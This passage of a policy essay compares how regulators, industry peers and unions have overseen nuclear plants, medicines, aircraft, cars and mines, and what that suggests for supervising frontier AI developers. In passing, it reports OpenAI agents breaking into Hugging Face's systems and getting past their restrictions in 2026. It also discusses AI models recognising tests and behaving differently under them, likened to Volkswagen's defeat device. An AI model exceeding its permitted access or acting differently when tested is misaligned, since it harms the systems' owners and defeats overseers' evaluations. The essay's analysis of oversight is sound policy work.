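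Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with a Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry. Since July 2013 the authority has been able to make old plants meet new standards. International inspectors told the government in January 2016 that the authority had shown independence and transparency but needed stronger inspections and more competent staff (Claims Journal, 2016). But Kurokawa and Ninomiya dismissed the changes as cosmetic. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, a decision its predecessor would hardly have considered.

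The new authority still has trouble combining independence with expertise. A "no-return" rule protects officials' independence by keeping them from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power, but advisers cited by JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, called the rule an obstacle to hiring well-qualified people. The authority has also taken in more staff on loan from private companies since 2012. The anti-nuclear group CNIC objects in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that some of these staff work in licensing, though it concedes that they are a small share of the authority's 1,064 employees and that the rules bar them from handling their own company's business.

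### The United States

Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, an arrangement that later failed in Japan. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 helped end it in the United States. Environmental groups cross-examined the agency's own scientists, some of whom said under oath that they doubted the emergency cooling systems would work as claimed. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and gave its regulatory duties to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose first members took office in January 1975, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

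A separate regulator was not enough to prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania four years later. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had faced a stuck valve like the one at Three Mile Island and made a similar mistake, without serious damage. Neither the NRC nor the manufacturer made sure that the Three Mile Island operators learned from it.

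The accident led the NRC to require expensive changes at plants already running or half built, which Japanese law did not allow regulators to do at the time. Reactors that started up in the early 1970s typically took five or six years to build, while those that started up in the late 1980s took about twelve. The most extreme case was the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Its owner first estimated the cost at about $75 million and eventually spent around $6 billion. The county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the finished plant closed without ever selling power commercially.

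Much of the American nuclear industry's trouble began before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities had already cancelled many orders as interest rates rose and demand for electricity slowed, and almost every plant had its own design. Congress and the NRC later combined the two main licensing steps so that builders could settle most objections before construction. Vogtle in Georgia, the first plant finished under the new system, was still years late and cost more than twice its original budget. Hearings and lawsuits added expense and delay, but France's advantage probably came more from building the same reactor repeatedly.

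Outsiders can also use the courts to force an American regulator to do its work. In 2011, the NRC's reviewers stopped examining a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A federal appeals court ruled against the NRC in August 2013, and staff finished their safety evaluation in January 2015, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The licensing case remains suspended for lack of money, so the ruling has not led to a licensing decision.

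A regulator that works in public can still give way to industry. The watchdog group POGO charged in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999) that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring anything of operators. Some of those decisions may have been technically sound, but the NRC's later handling of the Davis-Besse reactor was hard to defend. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection, then accepted the owner's request to keep it running until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

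### How much the accident record can prove

Accident counts are very weak evidence of which system is safest. If serious accidents happen at a constant rate r per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), the chance of having none in n reactor-years is e^(−rn). American light-water reactors have run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years with one core meltdown. Japan's had run for roughly 1,500 by March 2011, when the Fukushima cores melted in a single accident. France's have run for about 2,300 without a meltdown.

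If French reactors had the American accident rate, the chance of a clean record so far would be about 63%. At the Japanese rate it would still be about 22%. The French record is therefore compatible with a system as accident-prone as the American or Japanese one.

Geography matters too, since few French reactors face natural hazards like those on Japan's Pacific coast. Companies also differ within a country. The Onagawa plant had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi but belonged to a different utility. It was closer to the 2011 earthquake and met a wave of similar height, but it shut down safely, largely because its designers had insisted on building it on higher ground.

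Officials' responses to warnings are better evidence than accidents, because warnings are more common. French officials acted on the Blayais flood and the Tricastin embankment, Japanese officials let TEPCO postpone its response, and American officials compromised at Davis-Besse. These few well-known episodes are not a fair sample, but they suggest that the problem in Japan was more that officials lacked the knowledge, legal power and career incentives to overrule TEPCO than that they were close to it.

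### How American utilities police one another

In 1979, after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit body that inspects their plants. None of the theories of capitalism would lead one to expect such an institution in a liberal market economy. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it continuously. The account of its methods that INPO contributed to the NRC's report is naturally favourable but unusually detailed.

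Members send operating data every month, and each INPO specialist watches about six plants for early signs of decline. A team visits each plant roughly every two years. The larger reviews use 18 to 25 experts, many of them borrowed from other utilities, who examine maintenance and management and watch crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the company's chief executive the result in person. Members must promptly report events that others could learn from, and some of the resulting recommendations are compulsory.

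If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's head speaks to the company's chief executive, then if necessary to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO's work costs about $110 million a year, funded mainly by members' dues. It has around 375 staff, including employees on loan from the utilities, and expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a study of the industry after Three Mile Island, explains that an accident at one plant would turn the public and politicians against all of them, so each utility had a stake in how well the others ran theirs. The stake was also financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damages exceed one operator's insurance, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, and the maximum is currently more than $150 million per reactor. Utilities also insure one another's property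 through a mutual company, which receives evaluation reports from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The pro-nuclear blogger Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance, which is plausible but poorly documented.

Utilities could also be frank with one another. In 1979 most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so a visiting engineer who found a plant's weaknesses usually did not work for a competitor. INPO keeps its reports confidential, forbids members to use them for competitive advantage and does not lobby for nuclear power. This confidentiality encourages frankness, but it also keeps the public from seeing the scores.

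INPO had the backing of a regulator, the NRC, that could close plants. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's leaders soon left. INPO also commits to making sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a utility fails to report.

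American plants became much more reliable over these decades, and the median plant now produces over 93% of its maximum possible output. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. INPO's effect is hard to separate from other causes, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was becoming stricter at the same time. INPO's inspectors, like the NRC's, failed to prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

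The conditions that made INPO work have recently weakened. Camacho reports that several reactor startups are reluctant to join, and only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had entered INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one startup said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. The NRC also plans fewer inspections of existing plants, which its chairman justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Participants in a February 2026 discussion warned that events of the past year had challenged the NRC's independence (Center on Global Energy Policy, *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, 2026). Strict oversight is one of the main reasons the industry polices itself, so if the NRC relaxes its oversight because of that self-policing, the industry will have less incentive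 to continue it.

### Could frontier developers do the same?

The nearest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, as The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its main achievement so far, an agreement to share information, resembles INPO's exchange of operating experience. All its members signed the agreement in March 2025, and it covers threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 lists what they have exchanged, including collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

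The developers have found a way to share warnings while protecting trade secrets and staying within antitrust law. This is a real gain, because Three Mile Island showed what can happen when a warning from one operator does not reach another. But the Forum's published arrangements include no inspections like those at nuclear plants, and no scores or penalties. Sharing is voluntary, so a developer can withhold embarrassing information.

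Frontier AI also has no equivalent to INPO's broad membership. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing information with other frontier companies, acknowledging that some are not members. A developer that left the Forum would lose little beyond a useful source of warnings, whereas a utility that left INPO would alarm its insurer and the NRC.

AI developers are exposed to one another's accidents only to a limited extent. A catastrophe that people traced to one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, no regulator halted the other developers' training. Customers who lost confidence in OpenAI could also move to a competitor, which electricity customers in 1979 usually could not do. Developers have no shared insurance pool like the utilities', so one company's accident does not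 automatically cost the others money.

Competition also makes peer inspection difficult. Most of the people best able to judge a developer's safety work are employed by its rivals, and an inspector who examined a new training method could take it back to their employer. An independent body with its own permanent staff could avoid this, but it would have to match the industry's pay, and INPO has relied on borrowed staff to keep its knowledge current.

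The regulator behind the Forum is much weaker than the NRC. Developers need no licence to operate, and they choose what to tell governments beyond what laws such as California's require. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers informally briefing officials on new capabilities or early test results, and calls for clearer protections for those who share information. Such protections might well lead to more reports, but judging by the nuclear industry, a regulator also needs some way to act on them.

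INPO has had more than four decades to refine its standards for reactors, which last for two generations. A visit every two years suits a reactor, but several new AI models may appear between visits. INPO's constant monitoring of operating data would transfer better to AI because it doesn't depend on a company recognising that something is wrong, which OpenAI was slow to do in 2026.

Legislation could create some of the missing conditions. Utilities share liability for one another's reactor accidents, for instance, because Congress required it in 1975, not because they had a tradition of cooperation. That was four years before the Three Mile Island accident gave them reason to worry about it. A legislature could make frontier developers join a common insurance pool on similar terms, which would give them a financial interest in inspecting one another, provided that insurers could price a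 kind of accident that has not yet happened.

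## What do medicines, aircraft and cars show about where expertise should sit?

Regulators can employ their own technical experts or rely on outside ones. In the early 1960s, American drug regulators employed their own doctors and scientists to judge new medicines. By the 2010s, American aviation officials relied largely on Boeing's employees to check Boeing's aircraft, and European car regulators relied on testing firms that the carmakers chose and paid. How well these arrangements worked is relevant to who should examine frontier AI models.

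### Medicines

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Pharmacies sold it without a prescription, and doctors recommended it for morning sickness although nobody had tested it on pregnant women. Pregnant women in 46 countries took it, and it caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies.

West Germany did not license medicines before sale. Companies decided when a drug was ready, and officials relied on doctors to notice any harm. Arthur Daemmrich's *Pharmacopolitics* (2004), which compares drug regulation in Germany and the United States, stresses the standing of German doctors, who spoke for patients and guarded their own freedom to prescribe. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that mothers of deformed babies had taken its drug thalidomide. The company withdrew it at the end of the month,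 after a newspaper had reported his suspicions. Grünenthal had already received hundreds of reports of nerve damage and kept selling the drug, and no official was responsible for reading those reports.

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA, which had seven full-time and four part-time doctors to review new drugs, gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency. Under the law of the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor, so she kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. After reading a British doctor's letter about nerve damage in patients, she also asked what the drug might do to a foetus. The company pressed her and her superiors repeatedly, then withdrew its application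 in March 1962.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that Kelsey was less exceptional than the legend suggests, because FDA scientists had spent the 1950s learning to demand better studies. In October 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked. Carpenter attributes much of the agency's power since then to its reputation. A company that misleads the FDA about one drug still needs its approval for the next, and doctors and foreign regulators take the agency's judgement seriously, so few companies fight it openly.

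Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide did not protect everyone, because Richardson-Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors as trial supplies, which it could do without approval. The FDA counted 17 American babies harmed by the drug, and later research suggests there were more. After 1962 the FDA controlled trials as well as sales.

Approval also delays good drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it, though the number fell in other countries too. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its benefits may have outweighed its harms, but practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in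 1975. Officials have a reason to err towards delay, because the public sees the victims of a bad drug but rarely hears about people who died waiting for a good one.

The FDA has since grown to thousands of drug reviewers and support staff. Since 1992 companies have paid a fee with each major application, now more than $4 million, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing drugs. In return the FDA works to deadlines, usually ten months for a standard review. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the danger in fee funding comes more from the deadlines than from the industry's money.

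### Aircraft

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both planes had new flight software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In each crash the sensor gave false readings, and the pilots could not recover from the dive.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came to approve the aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and openly criticized both Boeing and the FAA, but an international panel that the FAA itself commissioned reached many of the same conclusions.

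For more than 50 years, the FAA has used delegated certification, in which a company's own people check compliance on the regulator's behalf. It delegates because it has limited staff and manufacturers know their products best. It used to appoint individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorised whole companies instead. The programme was fully in place in 2009.

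Certification of a new Boeing aircraft began with a list of tasks. The FAA was supposed to keep the novel and safety-critical ones and delegate the rest. Boeing chose employees, known as authorised representatives, to judge whether each delegated item met the rules. It paid and supervised them, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's engineers. The FAA then reviewed the work, concentrating on what it considered risky, and issued the certificate.

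In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated those too. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff. Only 24 of the staff were engineers, six of them senior, so there were more than 60 representatives for each engineer.

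Important facts about the 737 MAX stayed inside Boeing, even when known to the employees authorized to act as the FAA's representatives. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the aircraft's new flight-control software, activated wrongly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training, and a representative agreed. In 2016 another representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings but did not take them to the FAA. Some of these failures to tell the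 FAA broke no rule. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

Hiring more engineers would not have solved all of the FAA's problems, because its managers sometimes overruled the engineers it had. They sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents doubted that anyone would act on safety concerns.

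There is a serious case for delegating certification to manufacturers. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers did most of this work, and aviation authorities elsewhere also delegate. Delegating routine checks of familiar parts may well free government engineers for harder problems. At Boeing, though, the FAA delegated the hard problems too, and the people who found them could not freely raise them with the agency.

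After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China, the EU and Canada grounded it before the FAA did. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose to do certification work on its behalf, and forbidding managers to interfere with them.

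### Cars

A carmaker in the EU needs approval for a new model. It can apply to the authority of any member state, whose approval is valid throughout the EU. Before the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, the authorities of the 28 member states seldom tested cars themselves. Testing firms did this, usually chosen and paid by the carmaker and often working in its laboratory. The exhaust test was a fixed routine lasting about 20 minutes.

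Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with a defeat device, software that recognised emissions tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Germany's motor authority, the KBA, had skilled engineers and close links to the country's most important industry, but neither it nor any other European authority found the software. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that none of them had looked for defeat devices before September 2015, although American regulators had found them in cars in 1995 and in heavy vehicles in 1998.

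European officials had known since 2004 or 2005 that diesel cars were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. The European Commission's own scientists measured the gap, and in 2012 they described a car that met the limits only between 20 and 30 °C. A Commission official replied that this was a clear case of "cycle beating", but the directors of the official's department later told the inquiry they had never heard about it. Most people assumed the test was unrealistic and carmakers were exploiting it legally. The Commission had the expertise to suspect otherwise, but its scientists had no power to act and nobody above them asked for an investigation.

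Relationships within the car industry's network discouraged regulators and testing firms from looking closely. Carmakers could choose the national authority with the lowest fees or the most flexible reading of the rules. A testing firm that ran extra checks would have had to pay for them and risked losing a customer, and some testing firms also advised carmakers on how to gain approval. Industry experts made up more than half of the working group designing a road test, and according to the European Parliament they delayed it by reopening settled questions. These close ties mostly gave officials the industry's explanation, rather than the inside knowledge that such ties are supposed to provide in coordinated economies.

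Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test whether diesel cars were cleaner on American roads than on European ones. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran more tests and demanded explanations. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and offered a recall. It admitted cheating in September 2015, when the regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

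The EPA had better safeguards than its European counterparts. It tested cars borrowed from private owners, and carmakers' fees went to the Treasury while Congress set the agency's budget. Even so, American officials had approved Volkswagen's cars since the 2009 model year, and about 590,000 had the cheating software before anyone detected it. The Americans' advantage was less in spotting the fraud than in taking the university's findings seriously and being able to withhold approval.

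German officials had some leverage once they chose to use it. Volkswagen agreed to a recall because the KBA was about to withdraw its approval, according to the German transport minister. The KBA also accused Fiat Chrysler of using a defeat device, but the Italian authority disagreed. Only the Italian authority could withdraw the certificate, because it had approved those cars.

### What made the difference

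| Case | Tests the company did not control | Power to withhold approval | Staff able to judge the evidence | Regulators or evidence abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, United States | None; Kelsey read the company's studies | Yes, and she used it | A few doctors and scientists | Reports of harm from Britain and Germany |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | None before sale | None | Mostly outside government | Little to learn from, as sales began there |
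| 737 MAX, United States | Few | Yes, but the FAA delegated most tasks | 24 engineers for about 1,500 representatives | China, the EU and Canada grounded it first |
| Volkswagen, EU | Rare before 2015 | Yes, but unused until the scandal | Some, with no power to act | American regulators forced the admission |
| Volkswagen, United States | University road tests, then official ones | Yes, and regulators used it | Yes | European road data prompted the research |

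Kelsey withheld approval of thalidomide without testing it herself, because she could see that the company's studies were weak and the law let her wait. Reviewing a company's own studies works when the evidence is weak but honestly reported. It would not have caught Volkswagen, whose results looked excellent, so independent testing matters most when a company may be hiding something or does not understand its own product.

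The home regulator was slow in both of the recent cases. The FAA was the last major authority to ground the American-made 737 MAX, and German officials missed a German company's fraud that American officials exposed. Foreign regulators face less pressure from the company's workers, shareholders and ministers. Their motives aren't always better, since they may be glad to embarrass a competitor of their own industry, but a company finds it much harder to win over several governments than one. Oversight by several governments fails as a safeguard if foreign regulators accept the home regulator's certificate without checking it, as most had done with the 737 MAX.

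The type of capitalism explains rather little. The United States, a liberal market economy, had a drug agency with strong gatekeeping powers and an aviation agency that let a manufacturer do most of its checks. It has had thousands of drug applicants over the decades but only one big maker of airliners, whose exports and jobs matter to every administration. Frontier AI has a handful of very large developers, so it looks more like aircraft.

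### An approval regulator for frontier AI

The idea of an FDA for AI became popular in 2023, when proposals for licensing frontier models began to circulate. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, is one of the more careful examinations of the idea. They defined approval regulation as a system in which the state requires a minimum amount of experimentation and bases its licensing decision on the results. They doubted that simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI.

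Carpenter and Ezell saw four difficulties with approving AI models the way regulators approve drugs. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, while a model changes with updates and has many uses. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on harms that have never happened. The risks can spread to people who never used the product. Finally, several companies may share responsibility, since one trains a model, another adapts it and a third runs it. Carpenter and Ezell thought that governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests before relying on approval.

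I think the spread of risk is a reason to require approval, because bystanders have not agreed to take the risk and cannot protect themselves by choosing another product. Aviation regulators also manage to approve a product that changes. But the 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and Boeing gained a lot by presenting new features as small changes. An AI developer could similarly call a much more capable model an update. An AI regulator would need a trigger for new approval that the developer doesn't control, such as measured capabilities or the amount of computing used.

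Approval at release would also come too late for some risks. Thalidomide reached Americans as trial supplies while the FDA was still refusing to approve it. A developer's internal use of an unreleased model is the closest equivalent, and OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions in 2026 during training and evaluation. The FDA responded after 1962 by controlling trials too. For AI, this would mean requiring developers to get permission before they use a model widely in-house or give it internet access.

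The time a review takes is a harder problem. At the rate of progress that the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow between 2.7-fold and 5.7-fold during a ten-month review. A model might be obsolete by the time it was approved, and a country that reviewed its own developers this slowly would lose the market to others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told it that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. He had an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection has merit, and any AI review would probably have to take only weeks and start during training.

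Supporters of approval regulation accept that governments are not ready for it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for giving it serious consideration and sets out a sequence of steps, some urgent in the next few years and others that should be well under way before any frontier model needs approval. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. These show that an agency can learn to assess evidence about AI products, but they are mostly narrow tools with one medical purpose, so they offer little guidance on general-purpose models.

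*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who should do the testing by comparing nine American auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It splits each audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where the possible harm to others was great, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. Private auditors did more where products were too many and too varied for a public body to check each one, as with radio devices.

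Based on this pattern, they recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most dangerous AI model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review company governance and security, and run simpler tests that only need a model's outputs. They estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

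Their comparison describes who does the auditing, and they say it does not measure how well the auditing works. This matters in aviation, where they class public bodies as heavily involved at all three stages. For the 737 MAX, Boeing employees collected most of the evidence and made most of the judgements. A government could formally adopt their recommendation and still drift towards delegation as its workload grew. An observer would learn more from the number of public engineers per company engineer, and from who may speak to whom, than from the formal division of duties.

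Since 2025 much of the debate has moved from a single agency to private checkers. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer, in return for protection from some lawsuits over misuse of their models. Specialist bodies could hire faster and pay more than a ministry. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) covers how to set up such bodies. Its sources include FDA guidance on showing that a laboratory method measures what it should and a 2025 standard for independent AI evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Drug regulation's rules for validating tests may transfer to AI better than its licensing does, because an unvalidated test is a poor basis for approving or refusing anything.

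Volkswagen's testing firms are a warning for this model. If developers choose and pay their checkers, a strict checker loses business. Stein and colleagues raise a similar concern about auditors who depend on the audited company to rehire them, and it also applies to the outside auditors that leading American developers have agreed to hire. Governments could reduce this risk by assigning the checkers and collecting the fees centrally, as the EPA does through the Treasury.

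Diesel cars also offer the closest precedent for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Experts told the European Parliament that the cars' software was too complex to check for cheating by reading it. They expected more from unpredictable test conditions and from making companies explain how their systems behave, and the EPA's demand for an explanation did lead to Volkswagen's confession. Both methods could help with AI, as could the EPA's practice of testing products already in use. But a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so its developer, unlike Volkswagen's engineers, may not know there is anything to disclose.

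## Do unions and worker representation make dangerous industries safer?

People who work with a dangerous technology often see a hazard before officials do, as Boeing's employees did with the 737 MAX. Their knowledge helps a regulator only if they recognise the danger, their employer cannot easily punish them for speaking, and they can tell someone with the power to act.

An explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a non-union coal mine in West Virginia, in April 2010. Federal investigators found that the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had recorded hazards in internal production reports but left them out of the official log that inspectors and miners could read. Staff also warned people underground when an inspector arrived.

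A union can make such concealment harder because its members are more difficult to dismiss individually and it can contact inspectors directly. A works council, an elected body of employees with legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes veto inside a firm, can do something similar. Both are usually stronger in coordinated market economies than in liberal ones. If unions and works councils make dangerous industries safer, coordinated economies should have an advantage in regulating those industries.

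### American coal mines

The United Mine Workers of America has safety committees at its mines. They inspect the mines themselves, accompany federal inspectors and, under an agreement with an association of coal companies, can shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases. Yet most studies of the 1970s and 1980s found either no benefit from unions or more reported injuries at union mines.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, examined 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, of which 355 had a union for at least part of the period. The study compared injuries per hour worked, allowing for each mine's size, age, productivity, location, mining method and recent record of injuries and penalties. Union mines had about 24% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations (95% confidence interval 14% to 32%), and about 65% fewer deaths (29% to 83%). The size of the effect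 on deaths is therefore much less certain.

Union mines also reported 35% more injuries of other kinds, such as repetitive strain. Deaths are hard to hide, but a miner who fears the boss may not report a bad back. Morantz concludes that union and non-union mines probably report minor injuries differently, which would help explain why unions looked useless or harmful in older studies that counted all injuries together. If so, the extra reports are evidence that workers speak up more when they have protection.

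However, a mine's safety may affect whether it unionises. Most researchers think workers are more likely to organise at dangerous mines, which would make unions look less effective than they are. The bias could also run the other way if operators who neglect safety are especially good at keeping unions out, though Morantz knew of no study confirming this. Comparing the same mines before and after they gained or lost a union would help check for bias, but only about 6% of mines did either. More than half of those went through a major disruption at around the same time, such as a new owner or a collapse in output. Morantz also had no data on the age, experience or pay of the miners at each mine, so the study shows a strong association but doesn't prove that unions made mines safer.

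The safety benefit of unions was concentrated in larger mines. Among the smaller half of mines, union mines did not reliably have fewer traumatic injuries than non-union mines, perhaps because a small workforce cannot staff an active safety committee. The overall difference in traumatic injuries was also small until the late 1990s.

### Close union elections

Close union elections come nearer to an experiment, since a workplace where a union wins 51% of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49%. Sojourner and Yang used this comparison in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* to study 31,052 American workplaces that voted between 1985 and 2009. Where the union won, federal safety officials inspected more often, cited more violations and imposed higher penalties. The share of inspections with a union representative present rose by about seven percentage points,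 from around 2% before the vote. One of the study's checks failed because the number of elections jumped at the 50% line, a sign that somebody may have been influencing close results, so Sojourner and Yang also adjusted for each workplace's record before the election.

More enforcement did not clearly bring fewer accidents. *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) compared workplaces where unions narrowly won elections with those where they narrowly lost, and found no detectable effect on the average accident rate. It did find improvement among workplaces that already had few accidents, most clearly in manufacturing and in larger groups of unionised workers. A comparison of the 50 states from 1992 to 2016, summarised by the Scholars Strategy Network, was more favourable to unions, finding 2.8% fewer workplace deaths for each extra percentage point of union membership.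 But states with strong unions differ from others in many ways that a statistical model can miss.

The coal results may be better than the general ones because federal inspectors must examine every underground mine in full at least four times a year. In Sojourner and Yang's sample, officials made only three or four inspections a year for every 100 workplaces. A committee that knows where the roof is bad is much more useful when an inspector comes every quarter than when one may never come. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, worker representation strengthens a good regulator but is a poor substitute for a missing one, which is discouraging for frontier AI.

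### Sweden and the United States

In the 1970s Sweden had some of the strongest unions in the democratic world and the United States some of the weakest. Kelman (1981), in *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden*, compared their workplace safety agencies and found that their rules were quite similar and that both tended to choose the more protective option. Other scholars have disputed this. Enforcement differed more. The American agency punished employers far more and controlled its own inspectors much more tightly. Lawyers and courts took part at every stage in the United States but were almost absent in Sweden.

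Swedish inspectors could probably be milder because employees' safety representatives were already watching in the workplace. These representatives may stop work that poses a serious and immediate threat to life or health. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* explains that this power covers danger to hired workers as well as to the company's own staff. The employer cannot simply overrule the representative, because work stays suspended until the authority has taken a position.

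Science for the People, an activist magazine sympathetic to the Swedish system, reported that representatives had used the power only about 25 times a year since it became law in 1974, and thought the threat of using it was usually enough. The low figure at least suggests that representatives did not use safety as a pretext for strikes, the obvious objection to giving employees such a power.

Sweden also has a much lower recorded rate of workplace deaths than the United States. *Evaluating Work* (Klaff, 2004) quotes international figures for 2002 of 1.4 deaths per 100,000 workers in Sweden and 4.0 in the United States. But the recorded rate was 4.5 in Austria, another coordinated economy with strong worker representation, and 7.2 in Canada. Countries count workplace deaths differently and have different mixes of industries, so these rates are weak evidence about the effect of unions.

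### Offshore oil in Norway and the Gulf of Mexico

Offshore oil allows a closer comparison, because many of the same companies drill in Norwegian and American waters. In March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating hostel for oil workers, capsized in the Norwegian North Sea and killed 123 people. Norway's safety system since then has relied on cooperation between the regulator, employers and unions. Workers elect safety delegates, who can halt work they believe puts life in immediate danger. The work stays halted until the regulator decides whether it may continue, and the delegates are not liable for what the stoppage costs. Unions and employers also meet the regulator in a national Safety Forum, and the regulator regularly surveys offshore workers about the risks they see.

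Most offshore workers in the Gulf of Mexico had no union when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities and also collected the government's oil royalties. In 1991 it proposed requiring companies to adopt safety management systems, but these were still voluntary in 2010. The presidential commission on the disaster found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters.

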